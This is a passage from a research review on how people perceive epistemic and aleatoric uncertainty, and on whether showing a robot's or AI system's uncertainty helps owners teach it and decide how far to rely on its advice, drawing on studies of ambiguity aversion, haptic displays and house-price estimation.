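The kind of uncertainty people perceive also affects how far their probability estimates are from 50%. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 150 basketball fans to estimate each team's chances in 28 college games. Fans who saw the games as more knowable gave more extreme estimates, which were 3.7 percentage points further from 50% for each extra point of perceived knowability on a seven-point scale. This analysis combined the epistemic and aleatoric ratings into one score, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

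Fans who see games as knowable might simply think the teams are less evenly matched. To rule that out, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked participants in later studies to rate the strength of each option, then fitted the formula

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{s_A}{s_B}\right)^{k}.$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that option A wins, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strength ratings, and $k$ measures how strongly a person responds to a difference between them. If $k$ is 0, every estimate is 50%, and a larger $k$ gives more extreme estimates from the same ratings.

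In one study, 199 participants judged which of two American cities had been warmer, either on average over the previous year or on one arbitrary day. They saw the yearly question as more knowable, and their $k$ was 2.17 for the year and 1.53 for the single day. If one city is rated twice as warm as another, the formula gives a probability that it was warmer of 82% for the year and 74% for the day. That difference is reasonable because the weather on a single day varies more than a yearly average.

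In another study, 100 students predicted a sequence of Xs and Os, then answered questions about temperatures on a future date. On the temperature questions, students who had been told to look for a pattern in the sequence had a $k$ of 1.44, and those told that the order was random had a $k$ of 0.97. This difference is harder to justify because both groups answered the same questions. However, the groups rated the weather questions as almost equally knowable (4.39 and 4.27), so it isn't clear that a change in perceived uncertainty caused the effect.

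If this carries over to robots, the explanation for a failure could change how much an owner generalizes from it. After seeing the robot drop two glass mugs, an owner who thinks the outcome is knowable might decide that it will always drop glass mugs, while one who attributes the drops to luck might expect it to do better next time.

People who know they lack knowledge aren't necessarily cautious. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked people to estimate how outcomes were distributed in a population. People allowed for roughly the right amount of natural variation, but their estimates were still overconfident because they didn't allow for their own ignorance, even though they were aware of it. An owner might therefore understand a warning about epistemic uncertainty and still trust the robot's "50%" too much.

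### Ellsberg's urns

People also tend to avoid betting on things they know little about. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from the first urn than from the second, and most would also rather bet on black from the first. No consistent set of probabilities explains both choices, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn. Economists call this preference for known probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

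Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people dislike betting on questions they know little about, but only when they see the answer as knowable. They cite a study in which people would pay more to bet on which of two apples had more seeds when the apples were still uncut than when someone had already counted the seeds. The bettors knew equally little in both cases, but in the second someone else knew the answer.

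Fox and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a bet on which colour is in the majority in the unknown urn. For someone with no reason to favour either colour, this bet and the two ordinary ones each have a 50% chance of winning. The majority bet depends entirely on a fact that someone could check, whereas a player betting on a single draw can choose the minority colour and still win by chance. Ambiguity-averse participants preferred the bets that involved more chance, as the explanation predicts.

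The wet cup, with its several hundred recorded attempts, is like the first urn, and the glass mug is like the second. An owner who sees "50%" for both, along with the kind of uncertainty behind each figure, might let the robot carry the wet cup but not the glass mug. For a single attempt, this preference does no harm because the robot is equally likely to succeed with either.

Over several attempts, though, the unknown urn is the better bet. Suppose a player draws a ball, puts it back and bets that the next ball will be the same colour. With the first urn, the player wins half the time. With the unknown urn, if every mixture is equally likely, the player wins about 67% of the time, because the first ball gives a clue to the mixture. Letting the robot try a cheap glass mug gives its owner the same kind of clue. Ambiguity aversion could discourage the attempts that would teach the owner most,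 although these experiments involved urns and natural events, not robots.

### Predicting an AI system

People may not separate the two kinds so clearly when they think about machines. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire about how predictable an AI system feels. They first asked 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. They then asked 20 others what it means to feel able to predict one. One person said that a system following rules should always give the same output for the same input, and that it would become more predictable with experience.

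Schuff and colleagues interpreted the first part of that answer as describing aleatoric uncertainty and the second as describing epistemic uncertainty. They added a third dimension, *effective predictability*, for the overall feeling that one can predict the system. They kept six of the 60 candidate statements, two for each dimension. Examples are "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves" (epistemic) and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior" (aleatoric).

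Schuff and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 200 people, who watched an imaginary system sort coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers varied how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was, which should have helped to separate the dimensions. But the scores for the three dimensions correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. A three-dimensional model fitted the answers about as well as a simpler one-dimensional model, and the researchers accept that the statistics support a single dimension. They keep all three for situations in which the scores might differ more, such as long experience with an erratic system.

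The choice of statements may have contributed to the overlap. The other aleatoric statement, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", doesn't mention randomness, and someone could disagree with it because they haven't seen enough examples.

A second study, also with 200 people, used a program that detects whether restaurant reviews are positive. Some participants saw a version with random noise added to its scores. The noise made them worse at predicting the program's answers, but they did not rate the program as less predictable. Explanations of the answers changed how predictable people found the program but did not make them better at predicting it. A robot's owner may therefore watch several failures without noticing that chance is causing them.

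### Knowable now or learnable from examples?

The word "epistemic" also has a slightly different meaning in these studies than in machine learning. In everyday thought, uncertainty is epistemic if someone could know the answer, perhaps by looking it up or checking. In machine learning, it is epistemic if suitable data would improve the model. The two meanings often agree, as with the Swahili word "kichwa", but not always.

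| What is uncertain | Could someone find out now? | Would more of the usual examples help the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| What "kichwa" means | Yes | Yes |
| How a coin landed that someone has tossed and covered | Yes | No |
| Whether a cup is wet, when the camera can't show it | Yes, by touching it | No |
| How the next coin toss will land | No | No |
| Whether a robot with a clumsy grip will drop the next mug | No | Yes, if they show a better grip |

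The wet cup is the case most likely to mislead an owner. Anyone can feel that a cup is wet, so the owner may think the robot can learn to tell too, and spend an evening giving it demonstrations that won't help because its camera can't detect wetness. The clumsy grip could cause the opposite mistake. If the robot drops some mugs and not others, the failures look like bad luck, and the owner may not try the training that would prevent them.

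Psychologists' advice on reducing uncertainty can seem to reverse the technical meanings of "epistemic" and "aleatoric". Ülkümen and colleagues suggest that people deal with epistemic uncertainty by looking for causes or asking an expert, and with aleatoric uncertainty by "looking for additional data". Following this advice would help an owner estimate how often the robot drops wet cups, but it would also lead them to collect more data for failures that more data won't fix.

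The rating scale wouldn't reveal this misunderstanding. In the basketball version, people rate how far they agree that the result "becomes more predictable with additional knowledge or skills". A robot's owner could agree with a similar statement about a wet cup while thinking of a person's knowledge, a new sensor or more demonstrations.

None of these studies asked people whether more training would fix a machine's failures, and there may be no direct test of the confusion yet. In the closest study, *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty*, Lob and Frey (2024) gave 185 people lotteries and imaginary choices, such as whether to invest in a company. They varied how much people could know about each option and how much its outcome depended on chance. Adding either kind of uncertainty raised people's ratings of both. An owner who is told that the robot drops wet cups by chance might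 likewise assume that it has more to learn.

Lob and Frey also found that people gave lower ratings for both lack of knowledge and chance when they learned about the options from experience. Some of the lotteries always paid the same amount, and people who sampled one of those would have been right to conclude that it involved no chance. For the other lotteries, lower chance ratings could be a mistake, since experience doesn't make a lottery less random.

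## Does seeing a machine's uncertainty help people decide what to teach it?

In the psychologists' experiments, people made judgements and placed bets but did not teach a machine. An owner who uses an uncertainty display while teaching a robot has to find the part of the task where the robot is unsure. Under Lee's proposal, the owner would also have to recognise whether missing examples or chance causes the uncertainty, and predict whether more teaching will fix the failure. Several experiments with robots have tested how well people find the uncertain part, mostly with a single measure of uncertainty. Researchers have studied the predictions much less.

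### Feeling where the robot is unsure

People can teach a robot arm by holding it and guiding it through the movements. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) put an inflatable plastic sleeve around the arm so that teachers would feel it swell when the robot was unsure what to do. The air pressure ran from 1 psi at 0% uncertainty to 3 psi at 100%. In a separate test on a stationary pipe, the smallest difference that ten people could reliably feel averaged 0.23 psi, or about 11 percentage points on that scale. This resolution is coarse, but it should be enough for teachers to notice a part of the task that the robot has never seen.

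Ten other people then taught a robot three tidying tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a ball in a basket. The researchers had trained it on five expert demonstrations of each task, with either the first or the last part cut out. Each participant guided the arm through the whole task, then demonstrated again only the part where the robot had seemed unsure. They did this with the sleeve around the arm, with it lying flat on the table, and with a percentage on a monitor.

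People spent less time on the second demonstration with the sleeve wrapped around the arm than with the flat sleeve or the monitor. The robot's uncertainty also fell significantly further after it retrained on that demonstration. People were better at finding the missing part with the wrapped sleeve than with the flat one, but not significantly better than with the monitor. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), the first account of this experiment, suggests that people using the monitor kept stopping to look up, which left pauses in their demonstrations. If so, the wrapped sleeve helped mainly by letting people keep their eyes on the task.

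No one taught the robot without feedback, so the experiment can't show how much any of the displays helped. It was also an easy case, because the researchers had created the uncertainty by withholding demonstrations of part of the task. Demonstrating that part was bound to be the right remedy, so nobody had to consider whether teaching would work. Even so, some participants expected the robot always to know how a task starts, and one asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?"

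A single pressure can show that a robot is unsure, but not what it is unsure about. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues later used three pressures while 12 people guided a robot arm through a mock welding task. The pressures stood for the arm's distance from the table's edge, its height and its angle. A swollen section meant the person should attend to that feature. One version gave each signal its own section of the arm, and another repeated all three in every section. A monitor showed the same information as percentages.

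Demonstrations improved about equally with the monitor and with the repeated signals, but people finished sooner with the repeated signals. Demonstrations improved less when each signal had its own section, because people had to keep moving their hands to feel all three. Everyone had first done the task without feedback as a baseline, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The signals also worked much like instructions, in that people had to follow them but didn't have to work out why the robot needed help.

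### Seeing the robot's plan

A robot's movements give its teacher some idea of what it has learned, but people can misread them. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment in which 12 people corrected a robot arm that was learning to fit the legs of a chair. In one condition, they could only watch the arm move. In another, a monitor showed balls at the points the robot planned to reach, green where an ensemble of policies agreed and red where the policies differed. In a third, an augmented-reality headset displayed the same markers in the room itself, and a wristband squeezed when the robot neared a point it was uncertain about.

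People who could only watch misread the robot 35% of the time. For example, one participant pulled the arm towards the right-hand leg when it had been reaching for the left. Nobody made this mistake with either display. The robot also placed the legs more accurately when people used a display to teach it, and most accurately when they used the headset. Several people still preferred the monitor because the headset was heavy.

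The uncertainty estimate probably contributed little to the fall from 35% to zero. A person who can see a ball on the left-hand leg knows which leg the robot is aiming for, whatever the ball's colour. To find out what the colours added, the researchers would have needed a version in which every ball looked the same.

### Teaching a rule that the learner cannot learn

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. They recruited 87 people online to teach an on-screen character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the character once without feedback and then once with it. With feedback on, the character moved towards the bin it expected to be right before the object went into the correct bin. In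 the full version, it moved faster when it was more confident.

Some participants taught a character with no preconceptions, and others taught one that started out strongly inclined to use the nearest bin. The rest taught a character that could not represent shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring. It had the same kind of problem as the cup robot, whose camera can't detect water.

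Without feedback, teachers tended to overestimate what the character had learned. Feedback made their estimates more accurate for the character with no preconceptions and for the one that ignored shape. It improved learning only for the character that favoured the nearest bin, whose teachers responded by showing it more objects from the outer ring. All the teachers had feedback on their second attempt, so practice may have helped them, but practice alone would probably have helped the other characters too.

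The teachers of the character that ignored shape had to judge whether more teaching would help, which is the central question in Lee's proposal. Feedback helped them see that it wouldn't, but it also led them to give significantly more examples than they had without it. Huang and colleagues report that the teachers kept trying to teach the outer-ring rule "until they finally realize it is impossible". The character's wrong guesses showed that it had failed but not why, and more teaching is a natural response to a wrong guess. A reliable warning that these lessons could not work might have saved the teachers the effort.

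Simulated teachers did better when Huang and colleagues gave them a list of the learner's possible limitations. After each piece of feedback, these teachers updated the probability of each limitation, and they could soon estimate the learner's performance almost perfectly. The human teachers had no such list, so if they didn't know that a learner could be unable to represent shape, they had little reason to suspect it until many examples had failed.

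Some participants saw the character move at a constant speed, so they knew its guess but not its confidence. They tended to overestimate how well it had learned the outer-ring rule. But it learned about as well as when its speed varied, and the number and choice of examples did not differ significantly either.

Huang and colleagues also tried the idea on a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Nine of the 17 students who taught it realised what the gaze meant, and only those nine taught better with it. The others thought the robot was watching the object or acknowledging the lesson. Hardly anyone noticed that the head moved faster when the robot was more confident, so this experiment gives little evidence about whether a clearer signal of confidence would help.

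### Showing how far a lesson carries

A guess about one object reveals little about how the robot would handle a hundred others. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, therefore measured how much each demonstration taught the robot about the whole task. They defined teaching efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{\text{share of test situations the robot can handle}}{\text{number of demonstrations}}.$$

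If seven demonstrations teach a robot to handle 94% of the test situations, the efficiency is 0.94/7, or 13.4%.

In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 novices taught a small robot arm to move through a maze from anywhere in a starting area. In one condition, they had no feedback. In another, after each demonstration they saw a picture of the paths the robot would take from 140 starting points, with successful paths in green and failures in red. The median efficiency was 7.6% without the picture and 13.4% with it. (Sena and Howard call this an improvement of about 180%, but it is an increase of 76%, to about 1.8 times the first figure.) Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference. Without feedback, people tended to stop too soon, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that people overestimate the learner.

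Showing every path in a picture is harder for a task such as picking plants out of a tray with 100 positions. In the second experiment, 36 plant nursery workers taught a robot to do this in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. Sena and Howard divided them into four groups of nine, which differed in how much they saw of the robot's own attempts.

| What teachers saw during a session | Average efficiency | Efficiency in the third session | Demonstrations that added little | Positions neither shown nor learned |
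|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 12.8% | 11.4% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the latest demonstration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Attempts at plants they chose themselves | 15.3% | 13.7% | 39 | 485 |
| Attempts at the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 27.0% | 6 | 827 |

Only the fixed set of five tests made teaching significantly more efficient. When a robot repeats what it has just seen, people can tell that it recorded the demonstration, but not whether it can do anything else. People who chose their own tests could have picked the corners and the centre, but they did not do significantly better than the group that saw no attempts. Novices may not know which tests are informative.

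The last column shows that the teachers who saw the five tests left more of the tray untaught than anyone else, though they wasted few demonstrations. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so a round of five took about two minutes and a session could fit at most seven rounds. Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers either ran out of time or stopped too early. An owner who cares more about what the robot can learn in an evening than about the number of demonstrations might want fewer tests.

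Neither experiment used an uncertainty estimate; the teachers saw where the robot succeeded and failed. The cup robot's owner could do the same by trying several different cups after each lesson. These tests can reveal failures that an epistemic estimate would miss because the robot is confident. But a dropped cup, like a wrong guess by Huang and colleagues' character, doesn't show why the failure happened, so the owner wouldn't know whether to fetch more cups to train with or a towel.

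### Showing teachers both kinds

The closest test of the whole idea used a classifier instead of a robot. In *Deep Learning Uncertainty in Machine Teaching*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2022) had non-experts train a classifier to recognise images of cards, guided by estimates of its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers then tested how well participants could predict the classifier's outputs, and investigated whether they could tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

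Participants who used larger or more varied training sets significantly improved their understanding of both kinds of uncertainty. Participants who relied on the uncertainty measure to choose their training images did not train the classifier significantly better, and they were no better at guessing its outputs. This is disappointing for Lee's proposal, because the estimates are supposed to help people choose what to teach.

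People who gather varied examples may also be more curious about how the classifier works, so the variety itself may not have caused their better understanding. And the lack of a significant improvement doesn't prove that the measures were useless. Still, experimenting with many different images could plausibly teach someone more about a classifier than following a number.

People did tell the two kinds apart in three situations: when they placed a new card in exactly the same position as a card from the training set, when they put different cards next to each other, and when they put something other than a card, such as a hand, beside or on top of a card.

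The side-by-side cards and the hand are close to textbook examples of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An image with two cards has no single right answer, so a good aleatoric estimate should be high, while a hand is unlike anything in the training set, so a good epistemic estimate should be high. Placing a new card where an old one had been keeps the position the same, so position can't explain any change in the estimates. In all three situations, people could deliberately change something and see how the estimates changed.

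In an earlier study, *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues asked 12 novices to think aloud while they taught a program to recognise sketches. Here too, simple changes to the drawings helped the novices understand the program, though some properties of deep networks confused them. People teaching a home robot have fewer chances to experiment like this, because every change to the scene takes effort and some attempts break things.

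Some of the confusion could also come from the estimates themselves. When de Jong and colleagues left a class out of a classifier's training, the estimates of both kinds of uncertainty rose for images of that class. A person who saw both numbers rise for an unfamiliar card would have been unable to tell which kind was responsible, even if they understood the display.

Sanchez and colleagues question whether people who teach machines need two measures of uncertainty, and their results give good reason to doubt that having both helps people choose the next training image. But Lee's claim is about predicting what a classifier would output after more training images, not what it will output now. A teacher would be using the distinction as Lee intended if they could tell from the two measures that an unfamiliar deck needed more photographs, while cards lying face down needed turning over.

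Sanchez has since studied how people test image classifiers and how they think AI works, but Sanchez's *Publications* page, which runs to 2026, lists no repeat of the card experiment. Alternatively, the software can use the two estimates itself, so the teacher doesn't have to read them, as in Celemin and Kober's method. They report that the method's components also improved people's experience of teaching.

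### Telling the teacher what is missing

A robot could also describe in words what it doesn't know. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell from these demonstrations whether the distance is unimportant or the person forgot to pay attention to it.

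In their model, the probability that someone demonstrates a path $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

Each $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight $\theta_i$ is how much that feature matters to the person, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the person attends to it while demonstrating. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ appears in the formula, so a product of zero could mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop, or that they cared but were thinking about the coffee. More demonstrations given with the same attention would not show which is true.

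The software first looks for features that vary suspiciously widely across the demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulated demonstrations, some optimised for that feature and some generated without regard to it. Suppose the observed variance is eight times as likely if the person ignored the distance to the laptop as if they considered it, and both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability that the person ignored it is then 8/9, or 89%. The robot reports, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests a few more demonstrations with that in mind.

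Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. People gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after only watching the robot. The explanation probably helps because it identifies something the person can act on, unlike a swelling sleeve or a pair of percentages. It also avoids a mistake that the aleatoric label could encourage. Software given only the first demonstrations might treat the varying distance as chance, and the teacher would then leave it alone, even though a few more careful demonstrations would resolve it.

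The robot can only ask about features it already has a way to measure. A robot that handles cups but has no moisture sensor could never report that it was uncertain about how to handle wetness, even though its owner would need to know this. Merker and colleagues also use a language model to judge which features are likely to matter, so that the robot doesn't bother people with irrelevant questions.

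Teachers can also improve with practice. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) found in simulation that a robot can learn a task badly even from demonstrations that all complete it. Variation in the demonstrations' path, timing or angle of contact lowered the robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points. The researchers used the results of such tests to create augmented-reality guidance, then trained novices with it in a controlled study of 20 participants. Robots learned better from the trained participants' demonstrations, even those given after the guidance was removed.

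Two months later, with no refresher, the trained participants still taught new tasks better than the others. Their robots' success rates were 24 percentage points higher at avoiding obstacles and an average of 39 points higher with unfamiliar fruits. Whether training can remove a robot's limitation therefore depends partly on who trains it. Two owners could start with identical robots that have the same uncertainty estimate for a glass mug, give them the same number of demonstrations, and end up with robots that break mugs at very different rates.

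## Do people respond differently when told which kind of uncertainty a machine has?

Owners will spend more time using a robot than teaching it. When it reports that it is unsure, they have to decide how far to follow its advice or trust it with a task. The most direct evidence on whether the kind of uncertainty affects that decision comes from people who estimated house prices with an AI system's help.

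Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) introduce the question with an example in *Balancing the Unknown*. Someone who wants to buy a luxury home in the city asks their aunt, who sells rural homes, what it is worth, and she can only give a wide range of prices. She might explain that she has little experience with such homes (epistemic uncertainty) or that their prices vary a lot (aleatoric uncertainty). Would the buyer trust her range more with one explanation than with the other?

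### Weight of advice

Holstein and colleagues measured reliance with a standard quantity called *weight of advice*. A person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and may then revise the estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Suppose someone first values a house at \$300,000. The AI system gives a range of \$360,000 to \$440,000, whose midpoint is \$400,000, and the person then raises their estimate to \$350,000. The weight of advice is 0.5, because the person moved \$50,000 of the \$100,000 between their first estimate and the midpoint. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting the midpoint gives 1. Holstein and colleagues discarded decisions below 0, where people moved away from the advice, and above 1.2, where they went well past the midpoint.

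Weight of advice works less well for a range than for a single figure. If the person's first estimate is \$380,000, which is inside the AI's range, and they keep it, the weight of advice is 0, as if they had rejected the advice. Wider ranges contain more first estimates, so the problem grows with uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues allowed for this in their main analyses by recording whether each first estimate fell inside the range.

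### One label at a time

The first experiment had 80 participants, recruited online in the United States. Half learned about aleatoric uncertainty, called "data uncertainty", and half learned about epistemic uncertainty, called "knowledge uncertainty". A tutorial explained where that kind of uncertainty comes from, how someone could reduce it and what it means for the AI's advice. Participants then had to answer every question in a quiz correctly to continue. Anyone who made a mistake saw the correct answer and could try once more.

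Participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical household income in the area. The AI gave a price range that extended from 3% to 90% either side of its midpoint. The researchers simulated this advice and set each midpoint too high or too low by three quarters of the stated uncertainty. A range of plus or minus 40% was therefore centred 30% away from the true price, regardless of its label.

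People relied less on the advice as the range widened. The label itself had no detectable effect, with a coefficient of −0.003 (p = 0.95). However, the statistical model also allowed the label's effect to change with the width of the range, so this coefficient estimates only the difference between the labels when uncertainty is zero and there is nothing for a label to describe.

A better test is whether reliance fell faster under one label than the other as uncertainty rose. The estimated fall was about 1.5 times as steep for knowledge uncertainty as for data uncertainty, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The standard error that Holstein and colleagues report implies a 95% interval that includes both no difference and a fall more than twice as steep for knowledge uncertainty, so the experiment, with 40 people per label, was too small to distinguish between them.

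Those slopes are for people whose first estimate was outside the AI's range. People whose first estimate was inside it revised their estimates much less, and the width of the range had little effect on them under either label.

In their results, Holstein and colleagues call the steeper fall in reliance for knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty a non-significant trend, but in their conclusion they present it as a finding, writing that participants showed "a more pronounced decrease in reliance". Their test does not support that. This matters because they suggest that a medical system might show only its epistemic uncertainty when it meets a rare condition, so that doctors notice the gap in its knowledge. That may be good advice for other reasons, but this experiment doesn't establish that the label would make doctors more careful.

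### Both kinds on one screen

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 homes. All of them took a four-part tutorial on both kinds of uncertainty, with a quiz after each part. During the estimates, one group saw only the AI's range. The other group also saw separate ratings for data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, each "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". The 16 homes covered every combination of the two ratings once.

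The average weight of advice was 0.475 for people who saw only the range and 0.446 for people who also saw the two ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.315). Among people who saw the ratings, reliance fell as either rating rose. The table shows the estimated fall compared with a rating of "very low", again for first estimates outside the range.

| Rating | Fall in weight of advice, data uncertainty | Fall in weight of advice, knowledge uncertainty | p-value for the difference |
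|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.134 | 0.033 | 0.125 |
| High | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.576 |
| Very high | 0.267 | 0.244 | 0.796 |

Average reliance at each rating also did not differ significantly between the kinds of uncertainty. Small differences remain possible, and the data don't rule out larger ones. At "very high", for example, the 95% interval for the gap ran from −0.04 to 0.14, and a gap of 0.14 would be fairly large when the overall average is about 0.45.

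Holstein and colleagues think people changed strategy between the experiments. They suggest that people who see only one kind of uncertainty take a lack of knowledge more seriously, while people who see both kinds treat them alike. But the first claim relies on the non-significant trend, and in the second experiment every estimated fall was slightly larger for data uncertainty. A simpler reading is that neither experiment found a reliable difference. The second experiment also differed from the first in adding verbal ratings and using a longer tutorial.

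People did respond strongly to total uncertainty. When both ratings were very low, the average weight of advice was 0.88. When both were very high, it was 0.18, and people kept their first estimate in at least half of those cases.

The itemised ratings may have made people more likely to reject advice outright. In an exploratory analysis, people rejected advice more often when they saw a high or very high uncertainty rating than when they saw only the range for similarly uncertain advice. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant for data uncertainty (p = 0.026) but not quite for knowledge uncertainty (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues suggest that naming the sources of uncertainty leads people to examine advice more critically.

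Another possible explanation is that the words "very high" may have put people off, whatever they referred to, because the comparison group never saw them. A third group that saw "total uncertainty: very high" would have shown whether separating the kinds mattered. Holstein and colleagues also did not test whether people were right to reject the advice, so more rejection isn't necessarily an improvement.

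### A result in the opposite direction

In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with the help of an AI system. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with predictions shown without uncertainty information, but randomness in the data reduced it more than limits in the model's knowledge did. Their *Layers of Uncertainty* (2025), which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, also reports that low uncertainty of either kind raised trust above the level for predictions alone.

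This is the opposite of the trend in Holstein and colleagues' first experiment. Designing a display around either result would be hard until someone repeats both, preferably with more people and the same wording.

The wording could matter a great deal. To someone outside the field, "randomness in the data" may sound like a fault in the data, and a prediction built on faulty data sounds worse than one from a system that still has something to learn. "Data uncertainty" is also an awkward name, because more data of the same sort will not reduce it. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' study had a tutorial and a quiz to help them avoid misreading the terms, but a household robot's owner would probably have neither.

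An average over many decisions can also hide an effect that occurs in only a few of them. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 people used forecasts to decide whether to turn off a power grid. The display showed the statistical spread of the forecasts along with a qualitative indication of how much confidence they deserved. The researchers expected the confidence information to matter most in borderline cases. These were cases where 25% to 50% of the forecasts crossed the danger threshold, since the better choice switched from leaving the grid on to turning it off somewhere in that range. An owner deciding whether to hand over a mug also faces a point where the better choice switches, unlike someone estimating a house price, so an experiment with robots would need plenty of borderline cases.

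### When it is right to rely on both equally

Everyone included in the analysis of the house-price experiments had passed a quiz on the two kinds of uncertainty a few minutes earlier. They may not have applied what they learned, but failure to understand the difference is an unlikely explanation for the results. In the first experiment, the advice was also equally inaccurate under both labels, so a participant who treated the labels differently would have been responding to a difference in quality that did not exist.

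For many single decisions, the kind of uncertainty should make no difference. Suppose the cup robot's owner again loses 10 points for a broken mug and 3 for putting it away by hand. If the robot has a 50% chance of success, the owner should take over, because letting it try has an expected loss of 5 points. That is true both for wet cups, which the robot has tried hundreds of times, and for glass ones, which it has never tried. An ambiguity-averse owner might still feel more comfortable with the estimate for wet cups.

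A planned trial, *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice* (2026), may show how strong that feeling is when people take advice. Participants will estimate the calories in photographed meals, see an AI system's estimate and revise their own. Groups will receive different information about the system's accuracy, but its expected accuracy will be the same for all of them. If people rely less on a system whose accuracy they know only vaguely, it can't be because they expect it to be worse. The registry entry lists the trial as in development and gives its closing date as the end of December 2026.

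Combining two estimates is a different kind of decision from handing over a task, and there the kind of uncertainty can matter. Suppose a person and an AI system both try to work out the typical price of houses with a certain description. Let $h$ be the variance of the person's error and $e$ the variance of the AI's, and suppose the two errors are independent. If the person gives the AI's estimate a weight of $w$, the variance of the combined error is

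$$w^2 e + (1-w)^2 h,$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{h}{h+e}.$$

The actual price of a house also depends on things the description omits, such as the state of the roof. If neither the person nor the AI system knows about the roof, it adds the same unpredictable amount to both errors. No choice of $w$ can reduce that amount, so it does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the AI gives the same wide range in two cases. In the first, it has little data on houses of this type, and its error about the typical price is as large as the person's, so the best weight is 0.5. In the second, its estimate of the typical price is exact, and the range is wide only because roofs vary. Here $e$ is 0 and the best weight is 1, so the person should adopt the AI's estimate completely. A wide range caused by chance is no reason for people to return to their own guess if they can't predict the variation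 any better.

By this standard, some of the participants' behaviour looks mistaken. They relied on the AI less when data uncertainty was higher, even though they had only a few facts about each house and probably couldn't see anything the AI had missed. In Asrzad and colleagues' study, people predicting insurance costs reacted even more strongly to randomness than to missing knowledge. In Holstein and colleagues' second experiment, the simulated advice tended to be further from the true price when knowledge uncertainty was higher, so there was a reason to discount it more in those cases. Treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike was therefore probably a mistake in that experiment, though it was right for the first experiment's advice.

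The argument changes when the person can find out something that the machine can't. The cup robot reports 72.5% for every cup because its camera can't tell dry cups from wet ones. The owner can tell by touching the cup, and can then replace that figure with 95% for a dry cup or 50% for a wet one. With the losses above, the robot is worth using only if its success rate is more than 70%, so the owner should let it carry the dry cups and carry the wet ones personally. A message that the robot's uncertainty comes from something it can't detect would help by giving the owner a reason to check.

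### Understanding that reliance does not reveal

People can also learn something about a machine's limits without relying on it any more or less. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 people to monitor a program that sorted photographs of animals. Everyone knew it had been trained only on cats and dogs. Half of them saw it make mistakes only on cats and dogs, while the rest saw it make mistakes only on other small mammals, such as squirrels. In both versions, the program marked each mistake with a yellow border to show low confidence.

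People were about equally willing to rely on the program whether it failed on unfamiliar animals or on cats and dogs, with averages of 3.60 and 3.51 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.73). But they reported a better understanding of how it worked when it failed on unfamiliar animals, averaging 3.18 compared with 2.85 on a five-point scale (p = 0.039). This was one of six comparisons, so the p-value alone is weak evidence.

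The written comments are more convincing. One participant whose program failed on other animals wrote that it "was lost when other animals were involved". People whose program failed on cats and dogs had to guess why, and suggested the lighting, the angle or the breed. Only the group whose program failed on other animals could have said what to add to the training data, although both groups were equally willing to rely on the program.

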